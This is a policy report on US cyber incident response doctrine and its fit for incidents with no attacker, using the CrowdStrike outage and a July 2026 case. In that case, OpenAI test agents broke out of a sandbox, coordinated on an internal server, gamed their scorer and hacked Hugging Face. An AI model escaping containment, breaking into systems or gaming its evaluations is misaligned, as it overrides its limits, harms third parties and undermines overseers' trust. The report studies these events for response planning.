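# Cyber Incident Response Doctrine and AI Crises Without an Attacker

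## How US cyber incident response works and what it assumes

Cyber incident response is the work of finding, containing and repairing damage to computer systems and the information they hold. In the United States, the systems' owners do most of this work. When the harm spreads further, federal investigators, technicians and intelligence analysts join in. Three documents shape the federal response: a 2016 presidential directive known as PPD-41, a national plan that fills in the directive's detail, and an incident handling guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards.

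These documents were written mostly with hackers in mind. An emergency involving artificial intelligence (AI) may not involve a hacker, but US officials will probably still start from the plans they have already rehearsed. It therefore matters how much of the doctrine depends on there being an attacker. This varies from clause to clause, and a fair amount of the text applies without one.

### What counts as an incident

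President Barack Obama issued PPD-41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, on 26 July 2016. Its principles guide the federal response to any cyber incident, whether in government or in a private company. More extensive arrangements apply only to significant incidents.

Under the directive, a cyber incident is an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the information on them, or the physical equipment they control. An incident may also include a vulnerability, in a system or in the procedures around it, "that could be exploited by a threat source", so a flaw that nobody has used yet can qualify. The White House did not define "threat source".

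A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to US national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Several related incidents can meet that threshold together. On federal networks, any incident that meets the separate legal test for a "major incident" at an agency is automatically significant. These definitions mention no culprit except the threat source, which is undefined.

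### Who does what

For any cyber incident, federal agencies must run three lines of effort at the same time.

Threat response deals with whoever is behind the incident. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads it for the Department of Justice, together with an interagency task force. Agents investigate at the victim's site, collect evidence, work out who did it, connect the incident to others, and look for further victims and opportunities to pursue or disrupt the people responsible. The White House said it put the FBI in charge because significant incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or "some other national security nexus".

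Asset response deals with the affected systems. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA staff help the victim protect its systems, close the vulnerability and limit the damage. They also look for other organisations with the same weakness and estimate whether the incident could cascade through a sector or region.

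Intelligence support, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, provides information on threat trends, identifies gaps in what the government knows, and supplies "the ability to degrade or mitigate adversary threat capabilities".

The organisation that suffers the incident, which the directive calls the affected entity, keeps the business running, handles liability and legal notices, and talks to staff, customers and the press. When the affected entity is a federal agency, this work becomes a fourth line of effort, led by that agency. When it is a private company, the government "typically will not play a role" in this work, and federal responders generally leave it to the company to tell other firms and the public. For an incident at an AI company, this would leave the company to disclose much of what outsiders might want to know.

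Two bodies coordinate the response. The Cyber Response Group is a standing White House committee of senior officials from about a dozen departments and agencies. It sets policy and settles disputes. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group is temporary and coordinates the operation itself. A National Security Council committee or the Cyber Response Group can order one formed, as can any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group. One must also form when a significant incident affects infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed because an incident there could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Its members normally include the three lead agencies and the agency responsible for the affected sector, and states, companies and foreign governments can join when the incident calls for it. The Unified Coordination Group has no powers of its own, and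 each agency keeps its legal authorities and control over its own people and equipment.

Under the annex, the group dissolves when the agencies no longer need "enhanced coordination procedures" (surge arrangements, with dedicated leaders, staff and facilities) for threat and asset response, or when the rest of the response no longer requires the authorities, capabilities or resources of more than one federal agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, with a report due within 30 days.

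That rule depends on the agencies' workload, not on whether anyone has caught the attacker or the danger has passed. A Unified Coordination Group could properly dissolve while the danger continues, as long as one agency could manage what was left. This hardly matters for an ordinary break-in, but it could matter a lot for a danger with no natural end. The directive has no arrangement for keeping a group partly active.

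### The handling cycle

PPD-41 divides labour among agencies, while NIST's Special Publication 800-61 covers what an incident team does and in what order. Revision 2, in force from August 2012 to April 2025, presented incident handling as a loop of four phases.

In the preparation phase, before an incident, an organisation picks its team, writes its policy, and settles who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. In detection and analysis, the team works out whether an odd signal amounts to an incident and how far it reaches. The third phase combines containment, eradication, and recovery. Containment stops the spread, for instance by taking machines off the network. Eradication removes the intruder and whatever they left behind, such as malicious software or hijacked accounts. Recovery restores the systems, commonly from a backup that predates the break-in. The order matters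 because an intruder who still holds a working password can get back into a restored server. In the post-incident phase, the team draws lessons that feed the next round of preparation.

Revision 3 keeps these activities and drops the loop. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that the loop suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope, and over within a day or two. Now recovery often takes weeks or months, and a lesson can be worth sharing long before the incident is finished. They reorganised the material around the six "functions" of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, and matched the old phases to the new functions like this:

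| Phase in revision 2 | Functions in revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus the Improvement part of Identify |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, plus Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

Detect, Respond and Recover make up incident response itself. Govern, Identify and Protect are everyday risk management that supports it, and Improvement runs continuously alongside all of them. Nelson and colleagues also dropped step-by-step instructions, because the details change too quickly and differ too much between organisations for one static document. They let organisations use whichever life cycle suits them, so the four phases remain a fair description of the work. The guide that federal officials now plan to rewrite for AI is this later, more abstract version.

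### The national plan and its status

PPD-41 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a national plan. The result, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), is a strategic framework for coordination and expressly not a set of tactical instructions. Companies can use parts of it but are not required to.

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision released for public comment in December 2024, divides the work into a detection phase and a response phase. Under the draft, federal activity begins when an incident reaches level 2 on a severity scale of 0 to 5, and an incident counts as significant at level 3. The draft covers only the cyber side of an emergency. Other federal procedures cover any injuries or wrecked equipment that result.

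Comments on CISA's draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) closed on 14 February 2025. In late August 2025, CISA still offered the draft on its page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* and described the update as work in progress. In July 2025, CISA's *NCIRP Background* listed the December 2016 version as current. CISA based the draft on the original wording of PPD-41 and copied its definitions, which suggests that the directive had not been revised when the draft was written. The plan or the directive may have changed since August 2025.

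### An intrusion, an attacker and a state to go back to

Three assumptions run through this doctrine, and some are easier to pin to a phrase than others.

The assumption of an intrusion is plainest in the NIST guide. Nelson and colleagues define the Detect function as the one in which "possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises are found and analyzed". The first half of their definition of an incident, which they take from federal law, concerns harm done "without lawful authority". All seven of their examples are attacks: flooding a website with traffic, stealing administrator passwords, sabotaging industrial controls, spreading ransomware, phishing for accounts, exploiting a flaw in network equipment, and tampering with a vendor's software before it ships. In PPD-41, the principle of shared responsibility is supposed to protect the nation from "malicious cyber activity". White House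 officials used the same phrase in the statement they released with the directive, saying they wanted the cyber response to be coordinated with action on physical consequences "caused by malicious cyber activity". That wording would not easily cover a pipe that bursts because of a faulty software update.

Threat response centers on identifying an attacker. Its listed tasks include "providing attribution", meaning establishing who carried out the intrusion. The 2016 plan lists "interdiction of a threat actor" among its threat response activities and "Forensics and Attribution" among the core capabilities the country needs. The 2024 draft rewrite puts more emphasis on the attacker. In it, CISA describes the response phase as work to contain, eradicate and recover from an incident, and also as the law enforcement and intelligence work needed to attribute it and "hold the perpetrators accountable".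 One of the coordinated tasks in that phase is to disrupt threat actors, and the intended outcome is that "Threat actor capabilities are degraded or destroyed".

The directive names the FBI as lead for threat response in significant incidents generally, with different arrangements for military and intelligence networks. The White House's reason was its judgement that such incidents often involve a possible state attacker or have some other national security nexus, which an accident can also have. The directive makes no provision for cases where that judgement turns out wrong, and all three lines of effort are compulsory. If an incident has no perpetrator, the FBI therefore still leads threat response, even though there is very little for it to do. That might be harmless, or it might mean that the agency with the largest claim on the site and the evidence is looking for an attacker who does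 not exist.

The third assumption is a known-good state, an earlier version of the system that responders trust and can restore. PPD-41 doesn't use that phrase, but its language implies the idea. One of its principles, "Enabling Restoration and Recovery", balances the needs of investigators against "the need to return to normal operations as quickly as possible". NIST's Recover function likewise calls for affected assets and operations to be "restored". Under the PPD-41 annex, the agency that owns an affected federal system makes the decision to restart it, with written advice from other agencies if the incident affected several agencies or services to the public. These provisions all assume that normal operations were sound. That is usually right after a break-in, because the system worked properly until the intruder interfered with it, but the provisions offer responders no help when the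 fault was there from the start.

### Whether the severity scale scores intent

The White House published a severity scale together with PPD-41, and an incident's level on that scale determines how much of the federal response is activated. If the level depended on an attacker's intent, an incident without an attacker would be hard to rate as severe.

The US scale takes an attacker's intentions into account. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists three criteria for the scale: scope and impact, observed actions, and "Intended Consequence", which it describes as an assessment of the attacker's intent and the potential damage. The observed actions are grouped into four stages of a break-in (preparation, engagement, presence and effect).

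It is doubtful that this amounts to scoring. The general definitions of the levels describe impact. The top level, emergency, covers an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of national government or the lives of Americans, and an accident could meet that description. CISA calls the scale a qualitative baseline for discussion and tells readers to weigh scope and scale as well as the activity they observe. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, has described it as a quick way to convey an incident's severity to senior officials.

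A separate CISA tool, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, calculates the score. CSIS lists eight factors in it, three of which concern a hostile party: what the threat actor did, where in the network the malicious activity was found, and the actor's capabilities and intentions. Reporting agencies do not have to fill in that last factor, because CISA's analysts assess it under the agency's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. In an accident, the analysts would have to decide what to enter, and their choice could change the score. According to the 2024 draft, the Cyber Response Group also considers threat intelligence and geopolitical context when it decides the level of a major incident. There will be little of either if there is no adversary.

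Researchers criticised this design early on, for other reasons. In *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, Harry and Gallagher (2017) said it was misleading to match actions and intended consequences to levels, because the same action can be a disaster for one organisation and trivial for another. Damage to computer hardware ranks high on the scale, they pointed out, but the federal government would have no reason to care if the hardware belonged to a youth soccer league. They also showed that the levels left officials a lot of room for judgement. An official could have put the 2014 Sony Pictures hack at level 1, as a private company's problem, or at level 3, as an assault on free speech, and it might have reached level 4 if it had led to military retaliation against North Korea.

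Harry and Gallagher's index measures scope, magnitude and duration. They applied it to a survey of 3,900 attacks that flood websites with traffic to knock them offline, and only five were severe enough to be a priority that might warrant government involvement. The three measurements would work equally well on an unintended outage, although Harry and Gallagher sort events by the attacker's apparent motive before measuring them.

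Other governments have rated incidents without considering intent. Canada's test, as described in the CSIS survey, measures how badly an incident harms things like public health, government services and national security, and how widely the harm spreads. CSIS's proposal for South Korea does count intent and gives "opportunistic or unintentional actors" the lowest mark for it, so an accident would score lower than a deliberate attack that did the same harm.

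### The evidence on the other side

PPD-41's first paragraph describes networked infrastructure as vulnerable to "malicious activity, malfunction, human error, and acts of nature", so its drafters plainly knew that computers can fail without an attacker. This is part of the good evidence that, despite the features described above, the doctrine is not adversary-centric (built on the expectation that a hostile person, group or state caused the incident).

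Under the doctrine's definitions, an event that makes a network unavailable is a cyber incident whether it was caused by a foreign intelligence service or a technician's mistake, and harm alone makes it significant. A Unified Coordination Group could form without anyone alleging a crime. The description of asset response doesn't mention a perpetrator either. The actions it lists are protect, mitigate, reduce and identify, and all of them apply to a bad software update. In that line of effort the doctrine is close to hazard-centric, meaning it starts from an unsafe condition, regardless of who or what produced it.

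The other documents offer support as well. Half of NIST's definition covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, which do not require an intruder. An AI agent that overstepped limits its operator had written into policy would arguably fit. Nelson and colleagues recommend that incident decisions take account of the organisation's other risks, and they list AI among the examples. The 2016 plan borrows its management structure from the National Incident Management System, which emergency services use for floods and fires and which applies to incidents "regardless of cause". Under CISA's 2016 text, a cyber incident can also result from one person's inaction.

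PPD-41's preamble is the weakest evidence that US doctrine covers incidents without an attacker, because a preamble creates no duties and the malfunction, human error and acts of nature it mentions never reappear in the operative sections. The definitions and the asset response tasks are much stronger evidence, since officials act on them. NIST's guide likewise counts natural disasters and power failures as adverse events, but Nelson and colleagues put them outside its scope. The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan reprinted PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident but left out the sentence that lets a vulnerability count as an incident before anything has happened. That sentence returned only in the 2024 draft.

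The criteria for starting a US cyber incident response are broad enough to include an incident without an attacker, but most of the response is aimed at pursuing one. In such an incident, investigators have nobody to find and intelligence agencies have little to collect, so nearly all the work falls to asset responders and the affected entity.

### Three ways an AI crisis can begin

An AI crisis could start with an ordinary theft or hack, in which case the doctrine would apply much as intended, but it could also start in at least three other ways. First, AI developers and government institutes run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and a result may reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Second, a model at work or under test may do something harmful that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. Third, someone may publish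 a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident fits some AI crises better than others. It fits a model's unplanned behaviour well if the model breaks into a network or deletes data, but badly if the model gives people harmful advice, because no system has lost its integrity, confidentiality or availability. It is less clear whether the definition covers a test result showing that a model is good at hacking. No event has occurred on a network, so the closest match is the sentence about vulnerabilities. But that sentence is about weaknesses in an information system, and the model is working as built; the weaknesses are in the systems it could attack. Published weights may eventually lead to an incident that meets the definition, when somebody uses a copy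 to do damage. Responders could then trace that person and repair the victim's computers, but every other copy of the model would still be in circulation.

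## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a national disruption with no attacker

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Nobody had broken in or meant any harm, so two of the doctrine's three assumptions failed. The third held, because the machines had worked the day before and could return to that state. The outage therefore shows fairly well how much of the US response depends on having an attacker.

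CrowdStrike is a US company that sells software for detecting and blocking hackers. Its main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of the customer's computers. Microsoft, the maker of Windows, estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, a figure that CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) published two days later. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged mostly to businesses and public bodies.

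The outage led Delta alone to cancel more than 5,500 flights, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024). The Social Security Administration closed its offices for the day. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes how 911 dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland handled calls without their computer systems, and how state troopers in Alaska published alternative numbers for people to call. At a hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

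### Twenty values where the software needed twenty-one

CrowdStrike released new program code for its sensors in phases, and customers could delay installing it. It also sent out small configuration files that described new hacking techniques. These went to every customer at once, 10 to 12 times a day. The company did not regard the files as code, so it did not apply the same precautions to them.

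CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for five months because every test and early rule put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to look up the value.

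On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a real criterion in that field. The company's checking tool passed the rule because the tool was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The sensor lacked a simple check on the length of the list, which would have prevented the error.

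A mistake like this in an ordinary application usually crashes only that application. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike put it there so that Falcon could monitor activity across the machine and stop intruders from switching it off.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

Stanford University's *Crowdstrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* reports that the crashes began at about 9:30 p.m. Pacific time on 18 July and that CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 10:27 p.m. After that, computers that had not yet crashed were no longer at risk, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

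Some of the crashed machines recovered by themselves when they restarted, contacted CrowdStrike's servers and downloaded a corrected file. Falcon's kernel component loads early in the startup sequence, so others crashed again before they could download the file. CrowdStrike could not fix those machines over the internet.

Somebody had to go to each of these computers, start it in Windows' stripped-down safe mode, delete the bad file and restart. An employee of a New York hedge fund told The Record that each reboot took him 10 to 15 minutes (*IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident*). By Friday afternoon he had fixed 50 computers, and his team had thousands to do. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, which many organisations had lost track of or stored on another computer that was down.

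It isn't clear how many machines needed this treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), written four days after the crash, says most customers simply rebooted and received the safe update. But in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of the September hearing, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers said under oath that repair began by hand and that most of the recovery came after the company automated it. Meyers was closer to the work, so his version is probably the better one, but neither source gives a count. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) dates the automated repair to 22 July, three days into the outage.

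By 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99 percent, within the normal weekly variation. These figures, from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), cover all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. The share of crashed machines back in service must have been lower on 24 July, but the company did not publish that figure.

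### How the government learned that it was not an attack

Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cyber official, got a call from the Situation Room at 4 a.m. Later that day she said she had called CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, and that he had reassured her the outage was not malicious. Just before 6 a.m. Eastern time, Kurtz announced that the company had isolated the problem and deployed a fix, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. CISA's first alert, at 11:30 a.m., attributed the outage to an update "and not to malicious cyber activity".

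The government had publicly ruled out an attack within about ten hours of the withdrawal. It relied on the vendor's word; CISA said CrowdStrike had confirmed the finding and mentioned no check of its own. Kurtz was right, and his company was in a good position to know, since it had sent the file itself. But CrowdStrike also had a large commercial interest in the answer, because hackers reaching customers through its software would have hurt the company much more than shipping a bad file.

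CISA then coordinated extensively. Through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with technology companies, it held online sessions that reached more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, according to CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike was already a member, so CISA already knew whom to call. CISA also posted repair instructions and kept updating its alert until 6 August. For state and local governments, a non-profit information-sharing centre arranged an emergency call with CrowdStrike's chief technology officer on the first day, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

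### No sign of a Unified Coordination Group

The government does not seem to have formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, PPD-41's main instrument for managing a significant incident. Neuberger described an "interagency task force" that officials assembled quickly. It assessed the effects on the government first, then sector by sector on electricity, hospitals, 911 and the national suicide hotline. CISA credited its industry partnership for the response. The Congressional Research Service's December 2024 summary of the executive branch's work listed the White House, CISA and the Federal Communications Commission, but mentioned no coordination group. Officials could still have formed one without announcing it, or Neuberger may have used a looser name for the same thing.

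PPD-41 would have allowed officials to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The outage was a cyber incident under the directive because it made millions of computers unavailable, and it plausibly became a significant one when 911 centres lost their systems. Officials may have decided that they didn't need the group because CrowdStrike had found the problem before most of them were awake.

They may also not have considered the outage a cyber incident. Neuberger called it an "IT-related patch" problem. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike's job in this case had been to keep the government informed, but that "where there is a cyber incident, then the responsibilities change" and the company helps the government identify the attackers. He was using "cyber incident" to mean an attack, a narrower meaning than the directive's. Eilts and Lynn (2026) complain in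 *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* that people withhold the label when nobody acted maliciously, and that response plans start only after somebody applies it. They cite the CrowdStrike outage as an example, but they get its date wrong and do not identify anyone who refused to call it a cyber incident.

The label affected whether PPD-41 required a review. The directive's 30-day review follows the dissolution of a coordination group, so if there was no group, no review was required. CrowdStrike itself conducted the most detailed public investigation and hired two outside firms to examine its code and release process. Swalwell noted at the hearing that some experts wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studies major incidents, to look into the outage, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike would cooperate.

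### Which lines of effort had work to do

Asset response was the busiest of the three federal lines of effort, and it needed almost no adaptation. CISA and the White House task force did much the same work as they would have after a destructive hack.

The affected entities did even more. Airlines, hospitals and city governments kept services going while they repaired their own computers, with help from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and outside contractors. Most airlines had recovered by the end of the weekend, but Delta accounted for about two-thirds of the world's cancelled flights on Monday 22 July, as Cho and colleagues report. Federal agencies, including CISA, were also affected, so the fourth line of effort applied to the agency leading asset response.

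Threat responders had nobody to pursue for the outage itself, and neither CISA nor the Congressional Research Service described any FBI role. But criminals began exploiting the outage within hours. They sent emails posing as CrowdStrike's customer support, phoned companies posing as its staff, registered lookalike web addresses and offered fake repair tools. One group distributed a malicious file that seemed to be aimed at CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America. People were easy to fool because they were looking for urgent instructions from a company they had perhaps never dealt with directly.

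CISA warned about this in its first alert and kept warning for a week, drawing heavily on CrowdStrike's intelligence team. The Center for Internet Security's *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (2024) relayed the warning to state and local governments. The outage was an accident, but it attracted real adversaries, and the parts of the doctrine that deal with adversaries were useful against them.

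This was also most of what intelligence support could do, apart from assessing what foreign governments might learn from the outage. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called it "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us".

### Why it went as well as it did

Some emergency calls did not get through during the outage, and CISA was judging its own work when it described its response as successful. Even so, nearly all the affected computers were running again within ten days, and the government needed no new powers or procedures to help. This is good evidence that the doctrine can work without an attacker when there is a known-good state to restore. Recovery was also easier without an attacker, because nobody was trying to disable the repaired machines again.

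The outage mainly supports the doctrine's division of labour, in which owners repair their systems, the vendor supplies the fix, and CISA shares information and looks for knock-on effects. It is weaker evidence for the doctrine's coordinating mechanisms, which officials may never have activated. The division of labour worked because CrowdStrike happened to meet three conditions that an AI company may not.

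CrowdStrike controlled the servers that sent out the faulty file, so it could stop sending it, and it had a list of customers to call. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has similar control and can withdraw a misbehaving version, but it cannot withdraw one whose weights it has published.

The cause was also easy to find, because the crashes were obvious and began right after CrowdStrike sent the file. Engineers usually can't trace a fault in an AI model to one wrong entry, because the model's behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of data. The harm may also build up slowly or appear only in some conversations, so weeks may pass before anyone connects it to a particular change.

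Finally, there was an earlier version to return to, although it was safe only because nothing in it set off the flaw. Deleting the file returned each computer to its state from the day before, but the 20-value mismatch had been in the sensor since February and remained there. CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July and planned to make the correction available for older versions of the sensor by 9 August. Going back to the earlier version let people repair computers before the explanation was finished. The full analysis came out on 6 August, a week after almost all the sensors were back.

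Reverting an AI model to its previous version may not give responders that time. The previous version may have the same dangerous tendency, unnoticed because nobody tested for it. And if the emergency is that a model has turned out to be very good at something dangerous, there is no faulty file to delete, and the company would have to stop offering the model altogether.

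## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, carried out by a company's own test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was a break-in, but under the federal guidance of October 2026 it would be a control incident, since neither the operator nor an attacker had instructed the agents to do it.

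The intrusion easily meets PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, and Hugging Face responded to it as it would to any other hack. The difficulties began when the intrusion was traced to a company that had not meant to attack anyone.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find security flaws and write programs that exploit them. To measure the models' full ability, staff left out the filters that normally block hacking requests. They relied instead on a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access. The agents could reach one shared internal server, which supplied software packages.

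In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to May, when agents in training that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes for one another on that server. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it. OpenAI did not explain the advice, but it may have mattered that the activity came from the company's own test, since signs of an unknown outsider on the same server would probably have alarmed them more.

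The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and told the manufacturer. These steps were containment, eradication and recovery much as the NIST guide describes them, and OpenAI finished them within two days. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

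Rebuilding a server works against an intruder who comes from outside, but OpenAI put the same kind of agents back onto the rebuilt one. It reported that the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained in the weeks when the old board existed. That suggests, but does not prove, that they picked up the habit in training, in which case rebuilding the server would not remove it.

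### How the two companies identified the source

On 10 July agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the server units that deliver its datasets, and copied four private code repositories. They read much less than they could have. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

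Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed it and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system ran the whole campaign, but that the company did not know which model powered it or who "the attacker" was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about agents attacking its own systems. While clearing up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they got in touch so that Hugging Face could revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the hack. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's internal server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face the same day and told the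 public on 21 July. (The duty to report, and what happens when notice comes late, belongs to the Medicare portal breach in the next section.)

### What the agents were after

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as the company's own report.

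According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by the end of 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

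OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be solved. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the code that marks a task as solved, but they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked.

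Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. OpenAI (2026) initially gave a different explanation in its statement of 21 July, which described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Protecting the answers better would remove one motive for a similar attack, but agents with impossible tasks would still have a reason to attack whatever might reveal how the scorer works.

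The evidence for a motive is the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI chose what they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

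### Threat response when the trail ends at a test

PPD-41 assigns attribution to the FBI-led line of effort, but the two companies did it themselves, in about a day once OpenAI began to look. Investigators knew whose computers had launched the attack, which models had carried it out and which test the models had been taking. They would ordinarily look next for the people who had ordered the attack, but nobody had ordered this one.

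It was still unclear why the agents had behaved this way and which decisions at OpenAI had allowed it. Wijk and colleagues explained much of the agents' behavior, but the agreed scope excluded the earlier training episodes, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. What is known about OpenAI's decisions therefore rests mostly on what the company has said. Readers who discussed the findings on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the restrictions. One wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

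Two other threat response tasks, linking related incidents and finding more victims, were as useful as ever. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and others found more. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, traced the agents' probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May and found that they had taken over two user accounts by then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but it acknowledged several other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Federal investigators with access to OpenAI's logs could presumably have done this work faster.

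PPD-41 gives them little reason to ask, because it generally leaves disclosure to the affected entity. OpenAI counted as an affected entity because its agents had taken over parts of its own infrastructure, even though its own test had caused the harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged that the company had disclosed too little. His office said in a November 2026 complaint that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 incidents of lost control and had made 27 public, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cited NBC News. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

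Hugging Face reported the hack to law enforcement and had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to sources cited in the Reuters story *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (The Straits Times). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Two months later the FBI had still not announced one. *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He contrasted them with people who create something lawful that a criminal then alters. Neither description fits OpenAI, which built its models lawfully and lost control of them without any criminal's involvement.

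### Whether computer-crime law reaches anyone

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. The agents' conduct would violate it if a person had done the same. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant’s own confession of guilt".

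The mental element of the crime is missing. Justice Department policy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), requires evidence that the accused knew at the time what made the access unauthorised. The staff who launched the test did not know that the agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A company can commit a crime through its employees, but only if particular employees had wrongful intent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. An agent's apparent intent does not substitute for theirs. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not rely on the current statute for these hacks.

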